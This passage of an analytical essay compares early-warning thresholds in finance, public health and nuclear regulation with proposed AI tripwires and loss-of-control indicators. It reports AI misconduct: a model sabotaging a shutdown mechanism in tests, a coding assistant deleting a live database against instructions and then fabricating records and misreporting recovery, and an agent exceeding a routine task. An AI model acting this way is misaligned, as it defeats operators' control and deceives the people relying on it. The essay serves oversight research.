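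They then tracked 15 indicators month by month. A signal occurred when an indicator reached an extreme part of its usual range in that country, such as the worst 10% of readings. The cut-off was the same percentile everywhere, but the level it represented differed by country. A signal counted as good if a crisis began within 24 months and as noise otherwise.

To compare indicators, they divided the false-alarm rate by the hit rate, both measured in months:

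noise-to-signal ratio = (share of calm months with a signal) ÷ (share of pre-crisis months with a signal)

An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of 1, and lower ratios are better. For each indicator, the percentile that gave the lowest ratio was chosen.

| Indicator | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|
| Real exchange rate (how overvalued the currency is) | 0.19 |
| Exports | 0.42 |
| Share prices | 0.47 |
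| Imports | 1.16 |
| Bank deposits | 1.20 |

Imports and bank deposits signalled a crisis more often when none was coming than when one was. Economists had plausible reasons for including these indicators, and a panel of experts might well have kept them. The problem could be found only by checking the indicators against the record of past crises and calm periods.

The best indicator, the real exchange rate, signalled in about 25% of pre-crisis months and 5% of calm ones. After a signal, the chance of a crisis within two years was about 67%, compared with 28% in an average month. The 67% figure is high partly because crises were common in these countries. If the prior probability had been 1%, as in the AI example above, the same signal would have raised it to only about 5%.

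The ratio is also a poor guide to where to set the threshold, because it doesn't account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An indicator that signals in 1% of pre-crisis months and 0.1% of calm ones scores 0.1, better than any in the table, but it misses 99% of pre-crisis months.

Predicting crises that the method was not fitted to is a harder test. *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), by Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo, examined how well the signals approach and two other models, all proposed before 1997, would have predicted that year's Asian crisis. The signals approach ranked countries by risk better than chance, but most of its alarms were false. The other two models gave little useful guidance. Berg, Pattillo and Eduardo Borensztein later checked forecasts made in real time at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and again found that the signals approach beat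 guesswork, but not by enough to rely on it alone.

Evidence from the 2008 global crisis is mixed. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel tested dozens of possible causes and found hardly any that explained which countries suffered most. Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos, who measured the damage differently, found that low foreign reserves and an overvalued currency had been useful warnings. Even with 76 crises to learn from, indicators that worked on past cases gave only partial warning of a new kind of crisis.

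A signal in this system does not oblige anyone to act. The European Union tried to add an obligation in 2011 with its Macroeconomic Imbalance Procedure. Each year the European Commission compares every member state with published thresholds for indicators such as the current account and private debt, then decides which countries need an in-depth review. Under the rules, it must not apply the thresholds mechanically. If a review finds an excessive imbalance, the Commission can recommend a corrective procedure that can lead to fines. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2018 that the Commission had found excessive imbalances in several countries, in some cases for years, but had never recommended the corrective procedure.

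### Reporting an outbreak and declaring an emergency

The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, require countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about dangerous outbreaks. Annex 2 of the regulations is a one-page flowchart for deciding which ones. A country must always report a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For other events, national officials answer four questions:

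1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country that answers yes to two or more of the questions must notify WHO within 24 hours, though each answer is a judgement. Annex 1 requires every country to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, so the review has a deadline as well as a threshold.

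Thomas Haustein and colleagues tested how consistently officials make that judgement in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, published in the WHO's *Bulletin* in 2011. They sent ten fictitious events to the offices responsible for reporting in 193 countries, and 74% replied. A separate panel of experts had judged five of the events notifiable, and a median of 82% of the offices agreed with the panel on those. For the other five, agreement was only 51%, close to chance.

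The flowchart was therefore fairly good at catching serious events, but by the panel's standard it also produced many false alarms. This may be the right balance for a notification, because an unnecessary report takes up some WHO staff time, while a missed one could lead to deaths. But officials in the study faced no consequences for saying yes. A real report can lead other countries to close their borders or stop buying food, and officials are reminded of this risk when they read the fourth question.

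The regulations partly allow for this. WHO can collect information from doctors, the press and other unofficial sources, then ask the country to verify it within 24 hours. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan and asked about it without waiting for a formal notification.

The next step has no such deadline. WHO's director-general decides whether to call an emergency committee and, after hearing its advice, whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define the term without specifying a number of cases or countries.

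| Outbreak | WHO learned of it | Emergency declared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days |
| Covid-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 days |

For the H1N1 row, the starting date is the American report of the first cases in California. Some of these outbreaks began small, so a gap does not necessarily mean an unjustified delay, but the West African gap is hard to defend. By 8 August 2014 there were 1,779 reported cases and 961 deaths. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials discussed declaring an emergency that month and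 worried that the affected countries might see that as hostile. An independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking concluded in 2015 that the delay was unjustifiable.

On the outbreak in eastern Congo, the emergency committee advised against declaring an emergency at its first three meetings and supported a declaration at its fourth. One of its concerns was that other countries would respond by closing their borders. On mpox, most committee members opposed declaring an emergency, but the director-general declared one anyway.

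WHO made its fastest declaration for H1N1, which turned out milder than many people had feared, and politicians in Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. That criticism may have made the organisation more cautious in 2014, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the staff shortages and political worries at the time.

In each of these outbreaks, WHO knew that something was happening before it declared an emergency. Much of the delay came from how large a step a declaration was. For years, officials had no intermediate level of alert, and declaring an emergency could hurt the country that had reported honestly. Even a declaration may not lead to action. The independent panel that reviewed the response to Covid-19 called February 2020 a lost month because many governments waited after the alarm to see what would happen.

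### Coloured thresholds at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote much more of its response in advance. In April 2000 it introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which replaced grades that critics found subjective. Operators report fewer than twenty performance indicators every quarter, and the commission gives each one a colour. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red.

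Government inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, also look for problems that the indicators don't cover. They colour each problem according to how much it raises the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

- green, below one in a million;
- white, from one in a million to one in 100,000;
- yellow, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000;
- red, above one in 10,000.

A published table, the Action Matrix, sets out what must happen next. One white result leads to an inspection of whether the operator has understood and fixed the cause. A yellow result, or several whites in the same area of safety, leads to a broader inspection of how far the problem extends. After a red result, or repeated yellows, a large team examines the whole plant, including how its managers treat safety. These are all threshold-triggered reviews. The last column of the table is a tripwire,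 because a plant whose performance is unacceptable is not allowed to run.

Only one American commercial power plant, Three Mile Island in 1979, has had a major core meltdown, so the commission had too few accidents to calibrate these thresholds on. For the indicators, it based the threshold between green and white on the normal range of past performance, so that white would pick out unusual plants. It based the higher thresholds on engineering models that estimate how failures of pumps, valves and power supplies could combine to damage the core.

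The most serious known miss came within two years. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. In one place, only a thin layer of stainless steel was holding back the high-pressure coolant. The plant's performance indicators had been green because none of them measured corrosion of the lid. Workers had seen signs of the problem, such as rust and boric acid clogging air filters unusually often, but nobody had connected them.

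The commission had suspected cracks in this kind of plant and drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of 2001, but it let the plant run until February 2002 after the operator objected. It did not officially rate its finding on the corrosion red until May 2003, more than a year after the corrosion was discovered. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the commission should have identified or prevented the corrosion but lacked accurate information about the plant.

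A broader audit by the same office, *Oversight of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Has Improved, but Refinements Are Needed* (2006), counted more than 4,000 inspection findings from 2001 to 2005, 97% of them green. Even so, the thresholds did trigger reviews, as 79 of the 103 operating plants had received extra oversight at some point. The auditors thought the commission had been slow to improve its search for early signs of decline. After Davis-Besse, it began paying more attention to safety culture, meaning whether staff report problems and managers act on them. Safety culture is harder to measure than shutdowns but probably more useful as an early sign.

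Another audit in 2013 found large regional differences in how many minor problems inspectors recorded per reactor. The plants may have differed, but inspectors may also have applied the same rules differently, which a precise threshold would not prevent.

No one can calculate how often the process would give warning before a meltdown, because no American power reactor has had one since the process began. Its record does show whether prescribed inspections happen and which problems they miss. The process is only one possible reason for the absence of accidents.

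### What AI can borrow from the three systems

| | Past events for setting thresholds | Who reviews | Must a review follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency crises | 76 crises in the original study | Economists at the IMF or in governments | No |
| Disease outbreaks | A few, of very different kinds | The affected country, then WHO | Yes for the country, no for WHO's emergency committee |
| Nuclear plants | One major meltdown, plus models and many small failures | Government inspectors | Yes |

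Currency indicators have the strongest statistical basis but the weakest link to action. Nuclear thresholds have the firmest link to action, even though there have been hardly any accidents to base them on. An AI company or regulator can therefore make reviews compulsory without a long history of disasters, but it needs that history, or a good substitute, to claim to know the triggers' hit rate.

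The method that produced the noise-to-signal ratio cannot yet be applied to catastrophic AI risks, because it relied on 76 financial crises and there is no comparable record of AI disasters. It could work for smaller, more frequent events, such as models getting around restrictions during tests, if companies consistently recorded both these events and the periods without them. The results would probably still weaken with new kinds of model, as they did with new kinds of financial crisis.

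The commission's way of separating green from white is easier to apply to AI. A company could order a review when a model's result lies well outside the range of earlier models, without first estimating how dangerous that result is. But the normal range for AI models shifts with every generation, while reactors of one design behave in much the same way for decades. The higher thresholds are harder to copy because engineers know how a reactor's parts can fail together, but nobody has an equally tested model of how an AI system's abilities lead to harm.

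Haustein's method can be used without waiting for a disaster. An AI company could write ten fictitious test reports and ask its own staff, outside experts and a regulator which ones should trigger a review. If they split evenly on half the reports, the wording of the threshold needs work before a real model reaches it.

The health and nuclear systems also show why outsiders need a way to start a review. A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade, just as a company that reports a dangerous AI capability may fall behind its rivals. WHO can question a government based on a press report, and nuclear inspectors can raise problems that don't appear in the operator's own figures. An AI rule that relied entirely on developers' test results would lack both safeguards.

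WHO's record shows the risk of attaching too many consequences to a single threshold. Its officials had only one alarm, which could do serious economic damage, and they argued about whether to use it while the outbreak grew. The nuclear regulator can respond to one white result with a modest inspection, which places little burden on the operator and doesn't imply that anyone caused a disaster. An AI company could likewise start with a few days of extra testing and reserve restrictions on the model for worse results.

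## Indicator lists and tripwires proposed for AI

Since 2021, researchers and policy institutes have published several designs for monitoring AI through indicators or thresholds set in advance. Most describe in detail what to watch but are vague about who must respond and by when. This gap is serious because in most of the historical cases somebody noticed the signs, and the warning failed after that.

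### Advances that open the way to others

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose a way to identify "canaries", advances in AI that give early warning of others. The name comes from the birds that coal miners took underground to detect foul air. Experts first identify milestones on the way to some future capability. Together they then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good candidate for a canary, since reaching it could speed up progress in several directions.

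Suppose, to take an invented example, that experts map the way to an AI model that could carry out a whole cyber attack alone.

| Milestone | What it would help with | Outgoing arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable memory of earlier steps | Recovering from errors, planning over several days, exploring unfamiliar networks | 3 |
| Recovering from errors | Planning over several days, the full attack | 2 |
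| Planning over several days | The full attack | 1 |
| Exploring unfamiliar networks | The full attack | 1 |
| Writing working attack code | The full attack | 1 |

Memory is the early warning sign (the "canary") here. A list of dangerous skills would probably leave it out, because reliable memory is useful to almost everyone and harms nobody by itself. Writing attack code looks more alarming but is only one of the capabilities needed. A review held when memory improves would give the most lead time, but it would be a false alarm if the remaining steps proved harder than the experts thought.

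The map also shows reviewers when several advances, such as better planning and better error recovery, share a cause and so shouldn't count as separate warnings.

Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with two maps, one of harmful effects of language models and the other of progress towards roughly human-level machine intelligence. They hoped that early warning would give the public time to influence a technology before its effects became hard to govern. But a milestone such as "reliable memory" becomes a threshold only when someone chooses a test and a score. Under this method, nobody is required to hold a review when a canary appears.

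The arrows are also only as reliable as the experts' theory of how AI will develop. If a model could carry out an attack without the kind of memory the experts expected it to need, the canary would give no warning, just as Israel's Concept gave none in 1973.

### Following one commitment from capability to safeguard

Holden Karnofsky's September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy institute, explains "if-then commitments", which tie capability thresholds to action. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023.

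That December, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) proposed six capabilities that could trigger such commitments. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company with such a policy, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

His most detailed example is a model that could advise a novice on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. In the primer he imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. He does not specify how much damage a weapon must be able to cause to count.

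The ideal test would give some novices the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then see how many in each group built a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky describes three substitutes:

- novices attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between people;
- a human expert plays the part of the AI over a chat service, and testers turn the questions that come up into quick tests for models;
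- the model answers written questions about biology and chemistry.

The written questions are inexpensive to run, but answering them is much easier than guiding someone through the work. A poor score is therefore reassuring, provided that testers have drawn out the model's best performance, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model could give such guidance. Karnofsky proposes that companies also design "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. A model that passes one might still lack the dangerous capability, but no better test remains that could show this, so he thinks the developer should assume that the capability may well be present.

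The commitment requires two safeguards. First, the model must reliably withhold the dangerous advice, even from a determined user. The developer counts this protection as sufficient only if a red team, a group hired to break the safeguards, tries and fails. Second, a terrorist group must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development once tests suggested that the capability was near.

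This is a tripwire in the full sense, but its weakest part is the reviewer, because the developer both runs and interprets the tests. Karnofsky expects the system to work in the long run only if qualified outside auditors emerge and governments make the commitments binding.

### Six candidate tripwires

Karnofsky chose his six capabilities by five criteria. Each must pose a plausible threat to society, need safeguards that are difficult to build, be specific enough to guide a limit eval, and be one that could arrive fairly soon. The potential damage must also be very large, meaning a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.

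| Capability | Limit eval | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a novice to a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt equally hard but safe laboratory work | Safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Raising a modest state weapons programme to the level of top experts | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts | The same safeguards, strong enough to resist states |
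| Raising a modest state hacking programme to the level of top intelligence services | Professionals attempt difficult attacks on organisations that have agreed to take part | An assessment of whether the model helps attackers or defenders more, then possibly strong safeguards |
| Finding valuable software flaws much faster | Specialists search for flaws with the model's help | As for state hacking |
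| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Experts compare the cost per changed vote with that of ordinary campaigning | A closer review, then restrictions or wider access |
| Automating AI research, or making AI progress much faster than in 2022–2024 | The model attempts AI researchers' real work, and the developer watches for faster progress | Protection of the weights from states, and a plan for detecting models that seek power |

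For three of the six "tripwires", two on hacking and one on persuasion, the first response is another assessment, which makes them closer to thresholds for a review. This makes sense, because a model that finds software flaws could help companies fix them before anyone exploits them, and restricting it might do more harm than good. Karnofsky considers the argument that a capability could cause very high damage weaker for the two hacking capabilities than for some of the others. He also points out that strict limits on persuasive models could favour people willing to break them, so allowing everyone to use the model might be safer.

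He developed the list by talking to AI companies, government institutes and subject experts, then roughly estimating damage with collaborators. None of the underlying threat analyses had yet become a detailed public report.

### Seven indicators of loss of control

Karnofsky's capabilities mostly concern what people might do with a model, while *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, concerns what a model might do against its operators' wishes. The paper takes the method of indications and warning directly from Cold War intelligence and cites Patton's article on war indicators. Loss of control here means that a system has moved so far outside its authorised limits that its operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results.

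They propose seven indicators:

1. scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate;
2. manipulation of vulnerable people, operators or other AI systems;
3. deception, by false statements or by leaving out important information;
4. self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction;
5. acquiring computing resources, permissions or data without authorisation;
6. goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere;
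7. drift, a gradual weakening of safe behaviour during use.

Indications can come from laboratory tests as well as real use. For example, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common, but some models still did it.

A six-level scale combines the indications into an overall warning.

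| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators together, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
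| 5, emergency | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies today, but their examples include an incident in real use, so the level must be at least 2. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. It also wrongly told its user that the data could not be restored.

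It is much harder to say whether the level should be higher. People discovered and contained the problem quickly, which fits an isolated incident at level 2. But the paper links the behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and three indicators in a single case is one sign of level 4, along with concealment and measurable harm. The wording doesn't make clear whether level 4 requires all of its signs or only one, so two careful reviewers could place the same event two levels apart. A scoring exercise like Ramsey and Boerner's would quickly expose this sort of problem.

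The scale also counts incidents without adjusting for how widely people use AI. If use grows tenfold and the rate of incidents stays the same, incidents will also grow about tenfold, and the level may rise even though the systems are no more dangerous. Counting incidents per million tasks would avoid this. The scale also needs an expiry date for old incidents, as the Air Defense Command's plug board, though crude, started over every six months.

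Some of the indicators are broad enough to cover ordinary faults. One example given of goal misgeneralisation is research that found security flaws in about 12% of some 7,700 files of AI-generated code. A reviewer can learn little about loss of control from that figure without the rate for similar code written by people.

The paper warns that by level 4 the systems may already be in use on a large scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to intervene. Strategic warning therefore has to come from the lower levels. But the scale doesn't assign anyone to review a change in level, such as a move from yellow to orange, or require any response to it. The paper calls for organisations to agree on responses beforehand and says safeguards are planned for a later publication.

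### Watching from outside the companies

An AI company may have reasons not to disclose the indications it finds. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examine how much outsiders could detect from public and commercially available information in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, and identified 12 traces that an AI system outside human control might leave.

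They rate each trace by how feasible it is to collect and how valuable it would be. Two traces score high on both: published conversations in which an AI system disobeys or manipulates the user, and work that is far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires. They also rate network traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models as highly valuable, but somewhat harder to monitor. Activity that continues for days at an inhuman pace is less useful because it is easy to imitate.

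Bollinger and colleagues consider two kinds of danger. In the first, an AI agent escapes and gathers resources, which they think would require abilities that current systems had not fully demonstrated. In the second, a legitimately deployed agent goes beyond what its operators intended. They prioritise the second because it requires no new capability. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was given a routine bug to fix, but it deleted and rebuilt the whole working system, causing a 13-hour outage.

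They also point out that operators tend to check an agent less carefully as it proves useful. An organisation could measure this by counting how often its staff reject or correct an agent's work. If corrections fall while the work becomes more important, the agent may have improved, or people may have stopped looking. Reviewers could find out which, but they would not know to ask from tests of the model alone.

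The proposed reviewer is an international network of monitors, independent of AI developers and with no industry funding. This would provide the kind of outside information source that nuclear inspectors and the World Health Organization have. But the proposal has no thresholds, and its ratings come from expert judgement without any measured false-alarm rates. Ordinary models often do more than a user asks, which could cause many false alarms. The proposal acknowledges that public information cannot reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that an agent running entirely on private hardware would leave far fewer traces.

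Better outside information still has to reach decision-makers. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), published by Stanford's Hoover Institution, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The company's R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but did not surprise most AI researchers, because papers, patents and commercial activity had already shown China's progress. Officials seldom talked to the researchers who knew about it. Chinese engineers were also writing software that made better use of the chips they had, while outside observers assumed that a country with restricted access to the best chips could not keep up.

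Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuously scanning such sources across all technologies, running exercises in which scientists work under a rival's constraints, and rehearsing response plans. They would also give policymakers a permanent devil's advocate who presses them to prepare for developments that seem unlikely. They want reviewers to ask, after a surprise, why officials had no contingency plan as well as why analysts missed the signs.

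Their framework sets no thresholds. Without them, someone scanning has to decide that a finding is important enough to pass on, and in the DeepSeek case the warning failed at that step. A simple rule might have helped, such as briefing named officials within two weeks whenever a Chinese model comes close to the best American ones on an agreed set of tests. But as with the other famous surprises, it is easy to write the right rule after the event. The experimental evidence on devil's advocates is also mixed.

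### RAND's case against tripwires

The sharpest objection to tripwires comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report by RAND, an American research organisation. The report is mainly about AI that could do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. AI models drafted most of the report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the drafting.

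The report recommends tracking five areas, each chosen because it bears on a dispute about where AI is heading:

| What to watch | Which dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Whether current methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
| Measurable gains in productivity | How soon new abilities change the economy |
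| Spending on training runs | Whether larger runs keep producing better models |
| Skills in hacking, biology and autonomous operations | Whether models are moving from knowledge to practical ability |

This is a good way to choose indicators, and it follows the same reasoning as Ramsey and Boerner's profiles.

Sarma and colleagues warn against turning these indicators into "trip wires" that automatically set off strategic responses. AI models have passed professional examinations, made tests designed to last for years obsolete and spread to consumers very quickly, but none of these milestones changed policy dramatically. They offer three partial explanations: thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. They see the indicators as a way to organise continuing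 assessment.

Yet the same report recommends that decision-makers set "explicit triggers for reassessment", tied to things they can observe. Its two examples are AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and more than 50% of AI research being "substantially automated". Either would mean revising any plan that assumes advanced AI is still a long way off.

### Whether RAND's two positions fit together

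They mostly do. The report rejects tripwires but accepts threshold-triggered reviews, which are easier to agree on in advance.

If thresholds are hard to specify, that affects reviews as well as tripwires. The 50% figure illustrates the problem. At a company where AI writes 80% of the code and runs 60% of the experiments, while people choose 90% of the research questions, one manager could say that the company crossed the threshold long ago, and another that it is nowhere near. The example about software projects is also unclear, because it doesn't specify the kind of project or how often the AI system must succeed.

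Even an agreed figure could be hard to interpret. The RAND report notes that AI companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace, so a rising share of automated work would not prove that progress was accelerating. The companies also hold the best data and may not want to share it. The report suggests that they start recording it now in a standard format, possibly under an industry agreement, because no company wants to be the only one reporting.

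These problems matter less for a review than for a tripwire, because a review triggered by mistake does little harm. But the two triggers would still need a definition, a named reviewer and a deadline. Otherwise planners could avoid the review by arguing about whether it is due.

On security, the report comes close to endorsing tripwires. It recommends setting protective measures before release, based on what models have demonstrated in tests, and cites companies' safety frameworks as examples. The report doesn't explain how this fits with its warning, but the two passages are probably compatible because they concern responses of different sizes. No one can write a national AI strategy years ahead, but a company can decide now how well it will guard the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

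The paper recommends that governments support research continuously, whatever they believe about AI timelines, and adjust help for workers as they see the effects on jobs. But programmes such as retraining take years to set up, so governments that plan to wait and see still need to prepare early.

### The reply from defenders of binding commitments

Karnofsky published both of his papers before the RAND report, but they contain replies to each of its objections.

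He treats disagreement about significance as a reason to commit early. People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who expect it in fifty years can accept the same promise, because the second group thinks it will require little beyond some testing. Agreement is easier to reach before a valuable product depends on the answer.

He grants that early thresholds will be rough, and expects companies to revise them as they learn. He also thinks useful commitments don't require perfect foresight, since many different threats call for the same safeguards. Secure storage of model weights, for example, would help against both weapons makers and foreign spies. Such safeguards can take years to develop, so a company that waits for the capability to appear before debating its response may have none ready. The RAND paper similarly concedes that on the shortest timelines there may be little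 time to observe and adjust.

RAND's historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Governments hadn't promised to act when a model passed a law examination, so their inaction doesn't show that they would have broken such a promise. A defender of commitments could say that it shows what happens without one. But passing an examination harms nobody, and doing nothing may have been the right response. To judge whether binding thresholds work, one has to look instead at what happened when developers crossed thresholds they had committed to.

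Karnofsky himself doesn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He suggests that early commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building more capable models. This protects responsible developers from being overtaken, but it also brings back the disputed judgement that a tripwire is meant to remove, at the time when competition is fiercest.

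He also thinks that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. The working group behind the loss-of-control indicators expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If both are right, most of the group's seven indicators should trigger reviews, and only a few clear events, such as an agent copying its own weights to an outside server, should serve as tripwires.

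### Expert judgement and the missing tests

None of these designs has evidence that its indicators or thresholds predict harm. They rest on experts' opinions, supported in some cases by examples.

| Proposal | What it rests on | Who must review | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | Experts' maps of which advances help others | Nobody named | Nothing fixed |
| If-then commitments | Expert discussions and rough damage estimates | The developer, later auditors and regulators | Specific safeguards or delay |
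| Loss-of-control levels | Four closed meetings, interviews, two crisis exercises and documented incidents | Nobody named | Nothing fixed |
| Open-source monitoring | 14 interviews and a literature review | A proposed independent network | Nothing fixed |
| Hoover framework | Historical cases | A proposed team and devil's advocate | Rehearsed plans, without a trigger |
| RAND triggers | A review of forecasting research | Planners in general | Revised assumptions |

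Documented incidents, such as the coding assistant's fake records, show that deceptive output occurs, but not how often it comes before a loss of control. Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their methods on real cases because nobody had confirmed any. They cite an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that has collected hundreds of incidents from conversations that users posted. This shows that outsiders can gather one kind of trace on a large scale.

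The most relevant data on expert judgement comes from an experiment described by Sarma and colleagues, in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, underestimated progress. The superforecasters were furthest off and were still too low in the second year, when the AI experts had improved. If the people who set thresholds make the same mistake, they will choose levels that leave too little lead time.

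Researchers could run better tests without waiting for a catastrophe. The canary maps date from 2021, so researchers could now check whether the milestones arrived in the order the arrows imply and whether progress sped up after the supposed canaries. No one appears to have published such a check. Independent judges could use the loss-of-control scale to score the same set of incidents, mixed with ordinary software failures, to see how often they agree. A partner could release harmless agents without telling monitors where or when, and the monitors' attempts to find them would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. In 2024, Karnofsky reported that experiments were under way to test whether a human expert can guide a novice through such laboratory work remotely. If even a human expert made little difference, his best-developed tripwire would need rethinking.

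## Why AI indicators are harder to define and measure than military ones

Patton defined an indicator as an action that the Soviets had to take before they were ready for war, and his lists were useful largely because those actions were necessary. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who applied his method to AI, define an indicator of loss of control as a behaviour that "could signal progression" towards it. They probably had little choice, because nobody knows what an AI system would have to do before its operators lost control of it.

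### Indicators without necessity

If an attacker can't avoid a step, failing to find it is reassuring. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance of an attack. They detect a certain step 90% of the time when an attacker takes it, but also think they see it in 20% of cases where no attack is coming. If every attacker has to take this step, seeing no sign of it lowers the chance of an attack to about 1.4%. If only 40% of attackers take it, the analysts would see it before only 36% of attacks, so its absence lowers the chance to only about 8%.

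Nobody knows the equivalent of the 40% figure for AI. A system could, for example, escape its operators' control without ever manipulating a vulnerable user, so reviewers learn very little from a clean record on that indicator.

Because the steps on the military lists were necessary, they also came in a rough order, so analysts who saw one knew what to look for next. The seven AI indicators don't follow from one another. A coding assistant that fabricates data this month won't necessarily try to acquire extra computing power next month. The indicators' warning levels form a scale based on the number and seriousness of incidents, not on steps a system has to go through, so reviewers can't use it to estimate how much time is left.

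The American military defines an indicator as information about an adversary's intention or capability to adopt or reject a course of action, in a definition quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. This assumes an adversary who chooses what to do, but an AI system might cause harm without one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines its operators, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. No test of a model would detect passive loss of control, because it is a change in people's behavior.

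### Tanks, software and data centres

The two kinds of indicator also differ in what observers can see and what they can compare it with.

| | Preparations for war | Dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Movements of troops, aircraft and supplies | Test results, incidents, spending on computing |
| Cost and speed | Expensive, often taking weeks | Sometimes only a software change |
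| Feared event | An attack, which everyone can recognise afterwards | Several competing definitions |
| Past cases | Many wars and crises | No catastrophe so far |
| Who holds the evidence | The enemy, though others can watch from outside | The developer, who decides what others may see |

Moving an army disrupts the economy and involves setting up field hospitals that satellites can photograph. The economic cost also makes bluffing less attractive. By contrast, an AI developer can make a model more capable by changing the software around it, with no sign visible from outside the building.

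Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to an army. Training a leading model takes large data centres, which outsiders can find and count. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power among the most robust signals they reviewed, but they warn that computing power is necessary and not sufficient for new capabilities.

AI progress can speed up without a matching change in the growth of data centres, so an observer who tracks only data centres could miss it. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.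 Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI.

The event that AI indicators are meant to warn of is also harder to agree on than the start of a war, which happens on a particular day. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count something as loss of control only if the operators can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the outcome. A bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 defines it more broadly, to include a system that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. The coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 arguably meets the bill's definition but not the narrower one, because people discovered and contained the problem.

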